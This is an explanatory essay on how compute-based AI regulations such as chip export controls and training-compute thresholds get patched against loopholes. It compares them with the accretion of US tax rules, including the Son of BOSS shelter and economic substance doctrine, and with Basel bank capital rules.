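# Closing loopholes in compute-based AI rules, and how regulation accretes

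## What compute rules measure and how gaps in them arise

Compute, short for computing power, means the chips on which developers build and run artificial intelligence (AI) and the amount of calculation those chips perform. Since 2022 governments have used compute to regulate advanced AI. They restrict sales of the most powerful chips, place legal duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of calculation to train, and require companies to report large projects to the government. Companies have already found ways around some of these rules, and other rules have covered products they were not meant to cover. Governments have amended the rules in response, sometimes within a year. Tax law and bank capital rules grew in much the same way over a far longer period, and AI rules could also become so complex that few people can manage them.

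### Three kinds of rule

An export control on chips requires sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain products to certain places. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first one aimed at AI chips in October 2022, for sales to China and Macau. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave national security and foreign policy as its grounds. BIS revised the rule a year later, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the more specific aim of keeping China from using such chips to modernise its military and extend its surveillance.

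Compute thresholds apply to models, not hardware. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one usable for many tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the developer of a model above this threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

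Reporting duties often apply only above a threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the US government about any training run above 10^26 operations, how they were protecting the finished model, and what their safety testers had found. It also covered anyone who owned a large enough cluster of chips, even if they had trained nothing on it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU threshold is still in force. Other reporting duties are triggered by an event, regardless of size. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system for reporting harms after a model's release, though it acknowledges that even mandatory schemes, such as those for reactions to vaccines, can have low compliance.

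### The three measures

FLOP measures the amount of computing done. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at full speed for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 A100s running for a little over five weeks. Real runs take longer because chips rarely sustain their peak speed.

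BIS rates chips by speed because a chip has no fixed total of work. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers (how many binary digits the chip uses for each). Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the length makes the two comparable. If a chip's results at different bit lengths differ, the highest counts. In an example from the legal text in the Federal Register (2025) of 16 January, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits gives a TPP of 4,800, as does 300 trillion at 16 bits. A TPP of 4,800 is also the main control limit. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 4,992, just over the limit.

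Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced-process logic, excluding memory. A hypothetical data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 would have a density of 6.7 if its logic covered 300 square millimetres, and 2.5 if it covered 800. Under the January 2025 text, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more fell into the strictest class once its density reached 5.92. The smaller version would have been in that class, while the larger one would not have been covered by the chip control at all, although both do the same work per second. BIS introduced this measure in October 2023 to fix a weakness in its first rule.

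### Why compute, and what it stands in for

Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, and a government could in principle regulate any of these. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are by far the easiest to regulate. A published algorithm is easy to copy, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Chips are physical objects that their owners can unplug, and large training runs need thousands of them in big, power-hungry data centres that are hard to hide. Very few companies make advanced chips or the machines needed to produce them. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had roughly 90% of contract production of the most advanced chips in 2020, that Nvidia had over 90% of the design of data-centre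 graphics chips, and that the Dutch firm ASML made all the machines that print the finest circuits. Those shares are several years old, but they explain why the US could expect a rule on a handful of firms to affect buyers around the world.

For thresholds on models, timing matters as much. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and usually does, because it has to budget for the chips. Test results come only once a model exists, and the number of users is known only after release. A rule about how to conduct training safely therefore needs a trigger that the developer can know in advance. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud company can check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model or its data. Training also costs more as compute increases. At the rather optimistic rental price they use, the final run alone costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP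 and about $70 million for 10^26, so small firms and universities mostly stay out of scope. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly notes that only a few companies can attempt such runs, and only once or twice a year.

Regulators care about harm, but compute is only indirectly related to it. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more training compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error on the training task), lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, neither of which a count of operations measures.

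Sara Hooker concluded that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", a judgement that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes with some sympathy. Heim and Koessler reply that she mistakes the purpose of a threshold, which they want only as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, leaving the choice of safety measures to later tests. This answers the complaint for harmless models caught by the filter, which face only some paperwork and a round of testing, but not for dangerous models that fall below it and get no closer look. A model could fall below the threshold if its developer uses less compute for training and more each time the model answers a question, since existing thresholds don't count the latter. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, illustrates this with a capability that would ordinarily take 10^26 FLOP of training but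 might take only 10^24 this way.

TPP is also a proxy. BIS wants to keep Chinese developers from training the most advanced models, but a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. In both cases the law has to use a measurable quantity, and gaps arise where that quantity doesn't track the law's purpose.

### Five reasons for an amendment

Avoidance means staying within the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. After October 2022, Nvidia and other designers built chips for the Chinese market that fell just outside the control limits. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this was legal, but BIS believed the chips could train AI models nearly as well as the forbidden ones.

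Evasion means breaking a rule and hiding the breach. A Chinese design firm might send the plans for a controlled chip to a factory abroad without the required licence. The factory cannot read a chip's total processing performance (TPP) off the design file and relies largely on what the customer declares. So in October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told factories to investigate any order involving more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use.

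An edge case arises when a rule applies in a way regulators did not intend, even though nobody is trying to evade it. Gaming chips are a common example. A lower TPP limit would have caught weaker data-centre chips, but also many consumer graphics cards. BIS wrote separate, lighter terms for chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

Technical change can make a compute threshold less effective even when everyone complies with it. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, developers go from a tenth of any fixed threshold to the full amount in about twenty months, so a threshold that once covered only exceptional models comes to cover ordinary ones. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let models below the threshold do what once took far more compute. The AI Act allows for both changes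 by giving the Commission power to amend its threshold.

The last reason is a change of policy. A new president revoked Executive Order 14110 because he wanted a different approach, not because someone had found a loophole in it.

Only avoidance, evasion and edge cases call for a patch, meaning an amendment or official guidance that closes a gap in an existing rule. Causes are better assigned to individual provisions than to a whole rule, because one rule can have several. The October 2023 rule addressed Nvidia's redesigned chips, the risk that factories would be deceived, and the gaming problem, and BIS also meant it to keep pace with technology. Some amendments have none of these causes. For example, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) of 14 February clarified which licence requirements and compliance dates applied to the strictest class of chips.

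Avoidance is hard to distinguish from technical change. Developers want more capability from less compute whatever the law says, because compute is expensive, so Heim and Koessler class gains in algorithmic efficiency as natural progress. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls particular ways of reducing training compute potential loopholes, because they leave a capable model below the threshold. One test is whether the developer would have done the same without the threshold. Nvidia plainly would not have designed its China chips as it did, but when an AI company shrinks its training run, outsiders will seldom know whether it would have done so anyway. The distinction matters because a regulator can respond to general progress by changing the threshold, but needs a specific provision to address deliberate avoidance.

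### The cycle

Patching tends to run in a loop, and the chip controls show each step.

1. The government publishes a rule. BIS has issued its main chip controls as interim final rules, which take legal effect before the agency has considered public comments. It argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The price of speed is that a rule binds people before its critics have tested it, and BIS acknowledged that it had expected some unintended effects.
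2. The regulated respond. Some redesign products or reroute sales, some cheat, and some stop selling things they could lawfully sell.
3. The regulator detects a problem. Avoidance is often visible, because companies advertise their chips' specifications and an unusual cluster just below a limit (economists call this bunching) is easy to spot. Evasion takes investigation. Edge cases arrive by post: BIS received 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 rule, covering 78 topics. But a firm that the rule catches by accident has every reason to write in, and a firm that slips through by accident has none.
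4. The regulator issues a patch, in this case about a year after the original.
5. The regulated respond to the patch. The October 2023 rule stopped Chinese companies from buying controlled chips for their foreign subsidiaries without a licence. CSET pointed out at once that they could still rent the same chips from cloud providers.

Covered models are harder to detect than covered chips because chips come with datasheets, while developers count the compute used in their own training runs. The California report warns, based on experience with an earlier AI policy in New York, that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many conclude that it does not.

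### Runaway complexity

Most rounds of patching a rule add text, and each new test has to work alongside the old ones. Complexity becomes runaway when it grows faster than the protection it provides, so a long rule does not necessarily have this problem. For example, if one patch adds ten pages and stops half of a leak, and the next adds twenty pages and stops a tenth of what remains, runaway complexity begins with the second patch.

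Some companies thought the chip rules were already becoming too complex after a single round. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand the October 2022 rule, and that other firms would "over-comply" by refusing legitimate trade. Another estimated that tens of millions of items would each need some check or marking. BIS denied that the rule was so obscure, but it simplified the chip calculation and listed reducing complexity as an aim of its 2023 revision. CSET still called the result "highly complex and extensive". The commenters had sales at stake and BIS was defending its own drafting, so neither is a neutral judge. Over-compliance is still the most serious complaint, because refusing legitimate trade does not improve security.

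The other half of the definition is much harder to observe. Pages, tests and exceptions are easy to count, but a chip that a patch kept out of a Chinese data centre leaves no record there.

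## How tax law grew by closing loopholes

Tax authorities have been closing loopholes for about a century, so tax law shows what many rounds of patching can produce. Legal scholars have also tried to explain why rules of all kinds accumulate and what harm this does. The fullest attempt is *Mozart and the Red Queen* (Ruhl and Salzman, 2003).

### Why the number of rules matters

Ruhl and Salzman imagine a kingdom in which every rule is worth its cost, easy to understand and free of special-interest influence. The usual complaints about regulation would not apply there, but Ruhl and Salzman think trouble would still grow as the rules multiplied. They define this problem, regulatory accretion, as the "progressive increase in the number of discrete regulatory compliance requirements", and treat it as a variable separate from the quality of any single rule.

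Ruhl and Salzman explain the harm with arithmetic problems. Adding 2 and 2 is easy, but doing it 100,000 times takes a lot of effort. If the problem is to add the chairs in a room to the tiles on its floor, somebody also has to collect information, and may miscount. If one problem asks for the answer to number 106 plus the answer to number 912, or if solving number 107 changes number 33, a single slip can spoil dozens of answers. They call this a system burden. A company can hire people to supply effort and information, but hiring helps much less when the difficulty lies in the connections between rules.

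Nobody has counted individual requirements, so Ruhl and Salzman look at proxies, all of which they find flawed. The Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, grew from 2,411 pages in 1936 to 68,571 in 1998. But it also prints proposals and long justifications, and repeals add pages just as new rules do. The Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the rules in force, is a better guide. It grew from just under 60,000 pages in 1970 to 134,723 in 1998.

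Governments have tried to reduce the number of rules. Florida's agencies repealed more than 5,000 in the 1990s but immediately began issuing hundreds of new ones. Agencies get little credit for repealing a rule and may have to defend the repeal in court, and the people who profit from the rule fight to keep it. Ruhl and Salzman also describe a "Red Queen" effect, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. Companies find a way around a rule, the agency responds, and the companies look for another way around. They quote a former head of enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who said at a law schools' conference in 2000 that the agency wrote such detailed rules because industry lawyers would "drive a truck through" a simple one. Ruhl and Salzman say the same cycle occurs in tax, and banks and their supervisors have gone through it over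 capital rules.

Their evidence that accretion causes violations is weaker than their evidence that it happens. They surveyed 500 environmental lawyers and got 168 replies. Of these, 64% called the sheer number of regulations a very important cause of noncompliance, against 44% for complexity and 13% for cost. Lawyers with government experience gave similar answers, which is evidence against simple bias towards paying clients. Still, these are only the opinions of the third who replied, and the claim that the number of rules actually causes violations rests mostly on the theory.

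The theory does explain why reviewing rules one at a time can miss the problem. An agency can estimate a new rule's direct cost, but not how the rule will interact with thousands of others. For the same reason, it is hard to know which rules to repeal. Ruhl and Salzman conclude that cutting rules cannot be the answer, and that agencies should prefer flexible designs such as tradable permits and performance targets. Their argument doesn't justify ruling out cuts. Removing many rules could still help even if no one knows which rule does the most damage, and 69% of their own respondents thought a large cut would improve compliance without harming the environment.

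The build-up of rules also slows repairs. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) gives the example of the EPA's limit on fine-particle pollution, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) compares this build-up to technical debt, the programmer's term for quick fixes that make software harder to change later.

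### What the growth figures show

In *The Idea of "Too Much Law"*, Sohoni (2012) doubts that page counts show there is too much law. One new federal statute may replace fifty inconsistent state laws, which adds pages to the federal books but leaves companies with less law to follow. Some counts have also fallen. Congress passed 580 public laws in 1999–2000 and 383 in 2009–2010. Her main objection is that nobody has said what the right amount of law would be, so a rising total cannot by itself show that there is too much.

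*Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) measured the growth more carefully by counting the words in US and German federal law from 1998 to 2019. It also counted explicit references from one section to another, which are a closer measure of Ruhl and Salzman's system burden than page counts are.

| Federal law, 1998 to 2019 | Words | Growth | Cross-references | Growth |
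|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regulations | 43.9m to 84.3m | 92% | 134,600 to 348,400 | 159% |
| US statutes | 15.2m to 21.4m | 41% | 80,100 to 112,100 | 40% |
| German statutes | 5.0m to 7.7m | 54% | 86,400 to 144,600 | 67% |
| German regulations | 3.9m to 5.4m | 39% | 33,500 to 47,100 | 41% |

US regulations had about 3.1 cross-references per thousand words in 1998 and about 4.1 in 2019, so they became more entangled as well as longer. The practical effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because most sections attract few references and the new ones went largely to sections that were already prominent, which readers have to learn anyway. German law shrank on every measure between 2005 and 2006, probably because parliament passed eight clean-up statutes in 2006, but then started growing again.

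*Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) finds that the main driver of legal growth in the United States and Germany was the expansion of the welfare state, with an expanding tax state to pay for it. It suggests that a more diverse and interconnected society may need more diverse and interconnected rules. On this account, much of the growth reflects new things that voters wanted governments to do. Tax law is a large part of the total, and *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code* (Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues, 2025) lists the Internal Revenue Code among the four longest titles of the US Code. But the total length of the law doesn't show how much was added for new programmes and how much to close loopholes, so telling them apart requires following the history of a particular loophole.

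### The Son of BOSS shelter

In the late 1990s accounting firms, law firms and banks sold wealthy Americans a tax shelter later called Son of BOSS, after an earlier shelter called BOSS ("bond and option sales strategy"). It depended on a partner's tax basis, roughly a running record of what the partner has invested. A partner who puts in $10m has a basis of $10m, and selling the stake for $7m produces a $3m loss. When a partnership takes over a partner's debt, section 752 of the tax code treats the relief as money returned to the partner, which lowers the basis. Whether the shelter worked depended on what counted as a "liability" under that section.

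The shelter used call options, which give the holder the right to buy something at a fixed price. The seller must deliver if the holder chooses to buy.

1. An investor buys call options for $10m. At the same moment he sells almost identical ones, with a slightly higher fixed price and the same expiry date, for $9.9m. His net cost is $0.1m.
2. He transfers both positions to a partnership. The right and the obligation nearly cancel out, so his stake is worth about $0.1m.
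3. He works out his basis. He counts the $10m he paid and ignores the $9.9m obligation, arguing that a duty that may never fall due is not a liability.
4. He sells the stake for $0.1m and reports a loss of $9.9m.

If he had subtracted the obligation, his basis would have been $0.1m and his loss zero. If he also had a $9.9m gain that year, perhaps from selling a business, the paper loss would offset all of it. At the 20% rate then usual on long-term capital gains, he would save $1.98m in tax by spending $0.1m plus the promoter's fees.

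The argument in step 3 had some basis in precedent. In *Helmer v. Commissioner* (1975), the US Tax Court decided that an option did not create a liability for a partnership. The government won that case because the narrow reading produced more tax there. Promoters later used the same reading to argue for less tax.

### From notice to regulation

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, responded in the late summer of 2000 with *Notice 2000-44* (2000), which worked through a version of the option trade and challenged the claimed losses. The notice also made the shelter a "listed" transaction, which investors had to report. A notice is quick to write but only states the agency's view, so the IRS still had to persuade judges.

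The idea was easy to copy with other instruments. In one variant, illustrated by the tax publisher Tax Notes, a partner subtracts only $2,000 of what the partnership has taken over. That leaves him with a basis of $1,000 in a stake worth almost nothing, which he sells to claim a $1,000 loss. Promoters got this result with loans whose stated principal was far below the cash advanced and whose interest rate was inflated to compensate. Others used short sales, in which the investor sells borrowed Treasury notes and the partnership takes on the duty to return them. The IRS's *Chief Counsel Notice 2003-020* (2003) advised the agency's lawyers on how to build cases against the option version and anything "substantially similar".

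In December 2000, Congress passed section 358(h), which covered transfers to corporations and required the Treasury to write matching rules for partnerships. The Treasury issued them in June 2003. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2003) describes a temporary rule that reached back to 18 October 1999 and a proposed system for later transactions. The Treasury made both final in May 2005 in the IRS's *Assumption of Partner Liabilities* (2005), which fills 25 pages of the Federal Register. The IRS issued a correction on 29 June, *Assumption of Partner Liabilities; Correction* (2005), and another twelve days later.

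These rules closed a loophole and also tightened an earlier fix, Section 358(h). That section had an exception for people who transferred substantially all the assets connected with a liability. According to an IRS summary, the 2005 regulations removed the exception for certain exchanges to prevent the abuse that Congress had been trying to stop.

The repair also affected people who had never bought a shelter. In a worked example in the IRS's *§ 1.752–7* (2014), a partner called A contributes land to a partnership, which takes over a $50 mortgage-type debt and a separate $100 liability. A's basis is $175, which is $200 for the land, minus $50 for the debt, plus A's $25 share of the partnership's debts. A must compare this with an "adjusted value" of $75. If A sold the stake with the $100 liability outstanding, the rule would cut the basis to $75 and eliminate the $100 loss. This stops A from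 claiming a loss before anyone has paid the liability, but an ordinary business with, say, uncertain clean-up costs must also do the calculation. The Tax Adviser warns accountants that the regulations affect many transactions that are not shelters.

Backdating also led to disputes, including a case reproduced in Tax Notes in which partnerships contested the IRS's use of the temporary rule's successor against their tax year 2000. A federal appeals court upheld the backdating in 2008, while several trial courts refused to apply the rule to earlier deals. The 2023 edition of the regulations still includes the IRS's *§ 1.752–6* (2023), which covers only liabilities that partnerships took over before 24 June 2003. One obsolete section does little harm, but it shows how rules accumulate even when each was added for a sensible purpose.

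The Treasury took a different approach in 2003, when it completed rules requiring taxpayers to disclose six categories of suspicious transaction, including listed shelters, deals sold under confidentiality and very large losses. Congress added penalties in 2004, up to $200,000 for failing to report a listed transaction. The IRS did not have to understand a scheme in advance for these rules to work, so they helped with detection, usually a regulator's slowest step. The Treasury later added one category and dropped two, a rare case of rules being removed.

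The IRS recovered a good deal of the money through a settlement it offered in 2004, which required investors to give up the whole claimed loss. By March 2005 it had collected $3.2 billion from 1,165 people. The final regulation came almost five years after the notice, when most of the deals it was designed to stop were already over.

### How an anti-avoidance standard works in court

The government could also rely on an anti-avoidance standard, which did not depend on the word "liability". This is a broad provision that disregards arrangements whose only real purpose is to escape a rule. Lawmakers could use one to back up a compute threshold, but tax courts have long experience with them. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer had set up a company, moved shares into it and dissolved it within a week so that she could take a profit at a lower tax rate. She had followed the words of the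 statute on corporate reorganisations, but the US Supreme Court ruled against her because the company had no business and existed only to carry out the plan.

Later judges turned this into the economic substance doctrine. Under it, they consider whether the deal meaningfully changed the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and whether the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than tax. In the option example, a judge would first ask what the trade could earn. Suppose an expert puts the expected profit at $20,000 before fees. That is about 1% of the $1.98m tax saving, and the fees would probably turn it into a loss. To assess the investor's purpose, the judge would look at the marketing material, the investor's emails and how closely the size of the tax loss matched a gain elsewhere. If the deal fails the test, the court taxes the investor as though it had never happened, without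 having to decide whether an option is a liability.

In *Klamath Strategic Investment Fund v. United States* (2009), the Fifth Circuit court of appeals used the doctrine against the loan version of Son of BOSS, holding that the loans lacked economic substance. But it spared the investors penalties because they had relied on professional advice. That was a serious weakness, since promoters supplied favourable legal opinions with the shelters.

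The same court had already rejected the short-sale version in 2008 without relying on the doctrine. According to Judge DeMoss's opinion, the government argued that the loss was "devoid of any economic content", but the court ruled for the government on the narrower ground that the duty to return the borrowed notes was a liability. So the original statute, read sensibly, may have been enough to stop that variant without the long regulation. Nobody could be sure of that in 2000, when *Helmer* pointed the other way.

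Other countries have written the standard into statute as a general anti-avoidance rule. Canada adopted one in 1988. Britain's, adopted in 2013, applies only if an arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", and an independent panel gives opinions on cases. Governments have had to amend these rules too. Australia rewrote part of its version in 2013 after the tax office lost several cases, and in 2024 Canada lowered the threshold for applying its rule and added a penalty.

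### Simple rules or certain ones

David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that an anti-abuse standard lets the other rules stay short. Rules written for common transactions will get some rare ones wrong. Normally that hardly matters, but tax advisers search for the mistakes and sell transactions that exploit them, so the rare transactions become common. Without an anti-abuse standard, drafters would have to cover every odd case in advance. In the case of Son of BOSS, Section 752 worked tolerably for ordinary debts, and few people would have cared how it treated options if promoters had not built a product on them.

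The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, in *Rules and Principles* (2002), went further and denied that detailed rules are always more certain. He thought they are when the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake. Where the conduct is complex, changes quickly and involves large sums, he thought broad principles give more certainty, because each new rule gives advisers another boundary to exploit. He drew on his earlier research with Valerie Braithwaite on nursing homes, which found that Australian inspectors applying 31 broad standards agreed with one another more than American inspectors applying over 500 specific ones. That is striking evidence against the usual assumption, but it may not carry over to tax, because nursing homes do not hire lawyers to find ways around the standards.

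The opposing worry is that people cannot plan around a test they can only apply with hindsight. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants opposed writing the economic substance doctrine into statute partly for this reason. Weisbach argued in *Ten Truths about Tax Shelters* (2002) that tax planning produces nothing of value to society, so deterring people from planning close to the legal limit does little harm. This is convincing for Son of BOSS, but less so for mergers and reorganisations, where companies have real business reasons for the deal and also choose the form with the lowest tax.

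Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied British accounting and finance, raised a different problem in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991). They used "creative compliance" to mean escaping a law's control without breaking its rules, which is close to what this account calls avoidance. They expected it to survive a change from rules to principles, because companies ask what a principle means, regulators issue guidance and examples, courts set precedents, and advisers soon work around those as they did around the old rules. So a standard stays short only if officials resist some of the demand for clarity, much of which comes from honest taxpayers.

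In 2010, the US Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code. Some appeals courts had required a deal both to change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and to have a substantial non-tax purpose, while others had accepted either. The statute requires both, and it counts expected profit only if that profit is substantial relative to the expected tax benefit. The penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the deal, and professional advice is no defence. Congress's tax staff expected the change to raise about $4.5 billion over ten years.

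There is little evidence of what codification changed. The IRS refused to publish a list of safe transactions, which kept the standard from hardening into rules in the way McBarnet and Whelan had described. But in 2011 it told examiners to get a senior official's approval before imposing the new penalty, and it kept that requirement until 2022, so the strictest part of the law was little used for a decade. The shelter market had also shrunk before 2010, so a fall in sales after codification would be weak evidence that the law worked. The accounting firm KPMG had paid $456m in 2005 to settle a criminal case over its shelters, including versions of Son of BOSS.

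The best evidence that a general standard can work where a specific patch fails is a single case. The telecoms company Liberty Global used a mismatch between two provisions of the 2017 tax reform to claim a deduction of about $2.4 billion. The Treasury had issued a backdated temporary regulation to close the gap, but in 2022 a federal district court in Colorado threw it out because the Treasury had skipped public comment. In 2023 the same court rejected the deduction under the codified economic substance doctrine, even though the transaction followed the words of the statute. The company appealed that ruling.

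### Check-the-box

Simplifying a tax rule can also open gaps. Until 1997 US law taxed an unincorporated business as a corporation if it had at least three of four features: limited liability, central management, freely transferable interests and a life independent of its owners. Lawyers could usually get the result they wanted by drafting the documents to fit, so the test added legal costs but did little to constrain how businesses were taxed. In December 1996 the Treasury replaced it with a rule that let most businesses choose their tax treatment by ticking a box on a form. A business with one owner could choose to be "disregarded", meaning that US tax law would treat it as a branch of its owner.

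The form also applied to foreign companies, and other parts of the tax code relied on the old classification. Suppose a US group owns a German company, which in turn owns a Luxembourg finance company. The Luxembourg company lends its German parent $100m at 6%. The German company deducts $6m of interest a year, which saves $1.8m at a 30% tax rate, and Luxembourg taxes the interest lightly. US law would normally tax the American parent immediately on interest that one foreign subsidiary pays another. But if the group ticks the box for the Luxembourg company, US law treats it as a branch of the German company. A company cannot pay interest to itself, so there is no interest for the US to tax. In Ruhl and Salzman's terms, the Treasury's answer to how companies are classified had changed the answer to whether this interest is taxed.

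The Treasury announced in January 1998 that it would stop these arrangements and issued regulations that March, but it withdrew them within months after companies and members of Congress objected. In 2006 Congress temporarily exempted many payments between foreign subsidiaries, which gave companies much the same result without their having to make the election. The Treasury estimated in 2009 that restricting the election for foreign companies would raise about $87 billion over ten years, but Congress did not adopt the proposal. Congress repeatedly renewed the 2006 exemption and made it permanent in 2025.

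## How bank capital rules grew

Bank regulation has gone through the same cycle of rule, workaround and repair as tax law. In *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil*, a 1976 lecture, the economist Edward Kane described how "bureaucratic controls and market adaptation chase each other round and round". He later called this the regulatory dialectic.

### The regulatory dialectic

Kane's main example was the cap that the American government placed on savings account interest rates from 1966. When market rates rose above the cap, banks attracted savers with electrical appliances and cutlery, so regulators restricted the gifts. Regulators then dropped the cap for deposits of $100,000 or more, and money-market funds began pooling small savers' money to earn the higher rates. By December 1975 those funds were a $3.7 billion industry. In March 1976 regulators proposed to stop banks from paying more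 than the cap on pooled money, which Kane expected to hurt banks far more than the funds' customers. He thought that officials who ban legal workarounds "steadily extend the reach and complexity" of their controls but still lag behind the people avoiding them.

The theory depends heavily on how quickly each side adapts. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, argued that bank managers adapt faster than government agencies, so rapid change in markets or technology can overwhelm regulators. Kane (1984), in *Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition*, illustrated this with a rule that forbids one firm to sell two products. Suppose separate firms can supply the products for 10, one firm can supply both for 8, and getting around the ban costs 3. Supplying both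 products despite the ban then costs 11, so firms obey. If new technology cuts the cost of joint supply to 7 and the cost of avoidance to 2, the total falls to 9, and the ban stops working even though the rule is the same.

Kane mostly studied price caps and bans that he thought had little merit. His theory explains why avoidance keeps returning, but it doesn't settle whether a rule is still worth having. Capital rules are a harder case because they address a danger that almost everyone agrees is real.

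### Five risk weights

A bank's capital is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main industrial countries, agreed the first international minimum, now known as Basel I. It required capital of at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, using five weights. Loans to the governments of rich countries counted at 0%, loans to their banks at 20%, home mortgages at 50% and loans to companies at 100%. Loans to some public bodies could count at 10%. A $100 company loan therefore required $8 of capital, and a $100 mortgage required $4.

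Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) reviewed the evidence for the Committee ten years later in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*. Large banks' average capital ratio had risen from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though the reviewers could not separate the effect of the accord from pressure by investors. They also found that banks had learned to exploit the broad categories. A loan to a financially sound company required the same $8 of capital as a loan to one close to bankruptcy, but earned less interest, so banks had a reason to move safe loans off their books and keep risky ones.

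The accord also covered promises to lend. A promise for more than a year counted at half its value until the customer drew the money, so a bank that had promised $100 needed capital of 8% of $50, or $4. A promise for a year or less counted at zero. Banks responded by offering 364-day credit lines, which they could renew every year. The customer got nearly the same assurance of funds, and the bank needed no capital. The Committee narrowed this gap in 2004 and closed it in 2017.

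| Capital for an undrawn $100 promise to a company | One year or less | More than a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I (1988) | $0 | $4.00 |
| Basel II, standard method (2004) | $1.60 | $4.00 |
| Basel III, final text (2017) | $3.20 | $3.20 |

Regulators took 29 years to close the loophole, and they did it by removing the boundary instead of adding another test. A smaller boundary remains, because a credit line that the bank can cancel at any time needs only $0.80 of capital under the 2017 text.

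Securitisation was a larger loophole. In a securitisation, a separate company holds the loans and pays for them by selling securities to investors. Suppose losses on $100 of corporate loans will almost never exceed $10. Under Basel I, a bank that held the loans needed $8 of capital. If the separate company made the loans and the bank guaranteed the first $10 of losses, the bank bore nearly all the risk, but the guarantee could count as a $10 exposure needing only $0.80. Jackson and colleagues put the ten largest US banking groups' outstanding securitisations, excluding mortgages, at about $200 billion in March 1998. That was over a quarter of their risk-weighted loans on average, although banks also securitised for reasons unrelated to capital.

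US regulators proposed a fix in September 2000. According to Carney's *New Rule on Bank Capital for Retained Interests In Securitizations*, it would require a dollar of capital for every dollar of certain interests that a bank kept in its own securitisations. A bank that kept a $10 interest in $100 of loans could therefore need more capital than if it had kept all the loans. Carney, a consultant to banks, called the approach "unusually aggressive". Regulators adopted a version in 2001, but other structures remained.

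*Securitization without Risk Transfer* (Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez, 2013) examines one loophole in the capital rules. Banks had set up vehicles that held $1.3 trillion of assets and funded them with short-term borrowing. The banks guaranteed the vehicles' investors but had to hold little capital against those guarantees. Banks with less capital did this more. When investors withdrew in 2007, the banks bore most of the losses. Kane (2008), in *Regulation and Supervision*, also blamed supervisors for leaving much of their work to credit-rating firms.

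### Letting banks measure their own risk

The Basel Committee responded to the problem of crude weights by making them much finer. Under Basel II, agreed in 2004, a bank with its supervisor's approval could estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year and use a formula to turn that estimate into a weight. On the formula's standard assumptions, a company loan with a 1% chance of default has a weight of about 92%, and one with a 0.5% chance has a weight of about 70%. A bank that lowers its estimate from 1% to 0.5% therefore needs $5.57 of capital for a $100 loan instead of $7.39.

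In *The Supervisory Approach*, Ward (2002) accepted the case against fixed rules, which are hard to write for a complex world and go out of date, but he also saw problems with relying on banks' own estimates. In another paper, he argued that the new accord did not suit developing countries, where markets and supervisors fail more often, and saw advantages in simpler and harsher rules.

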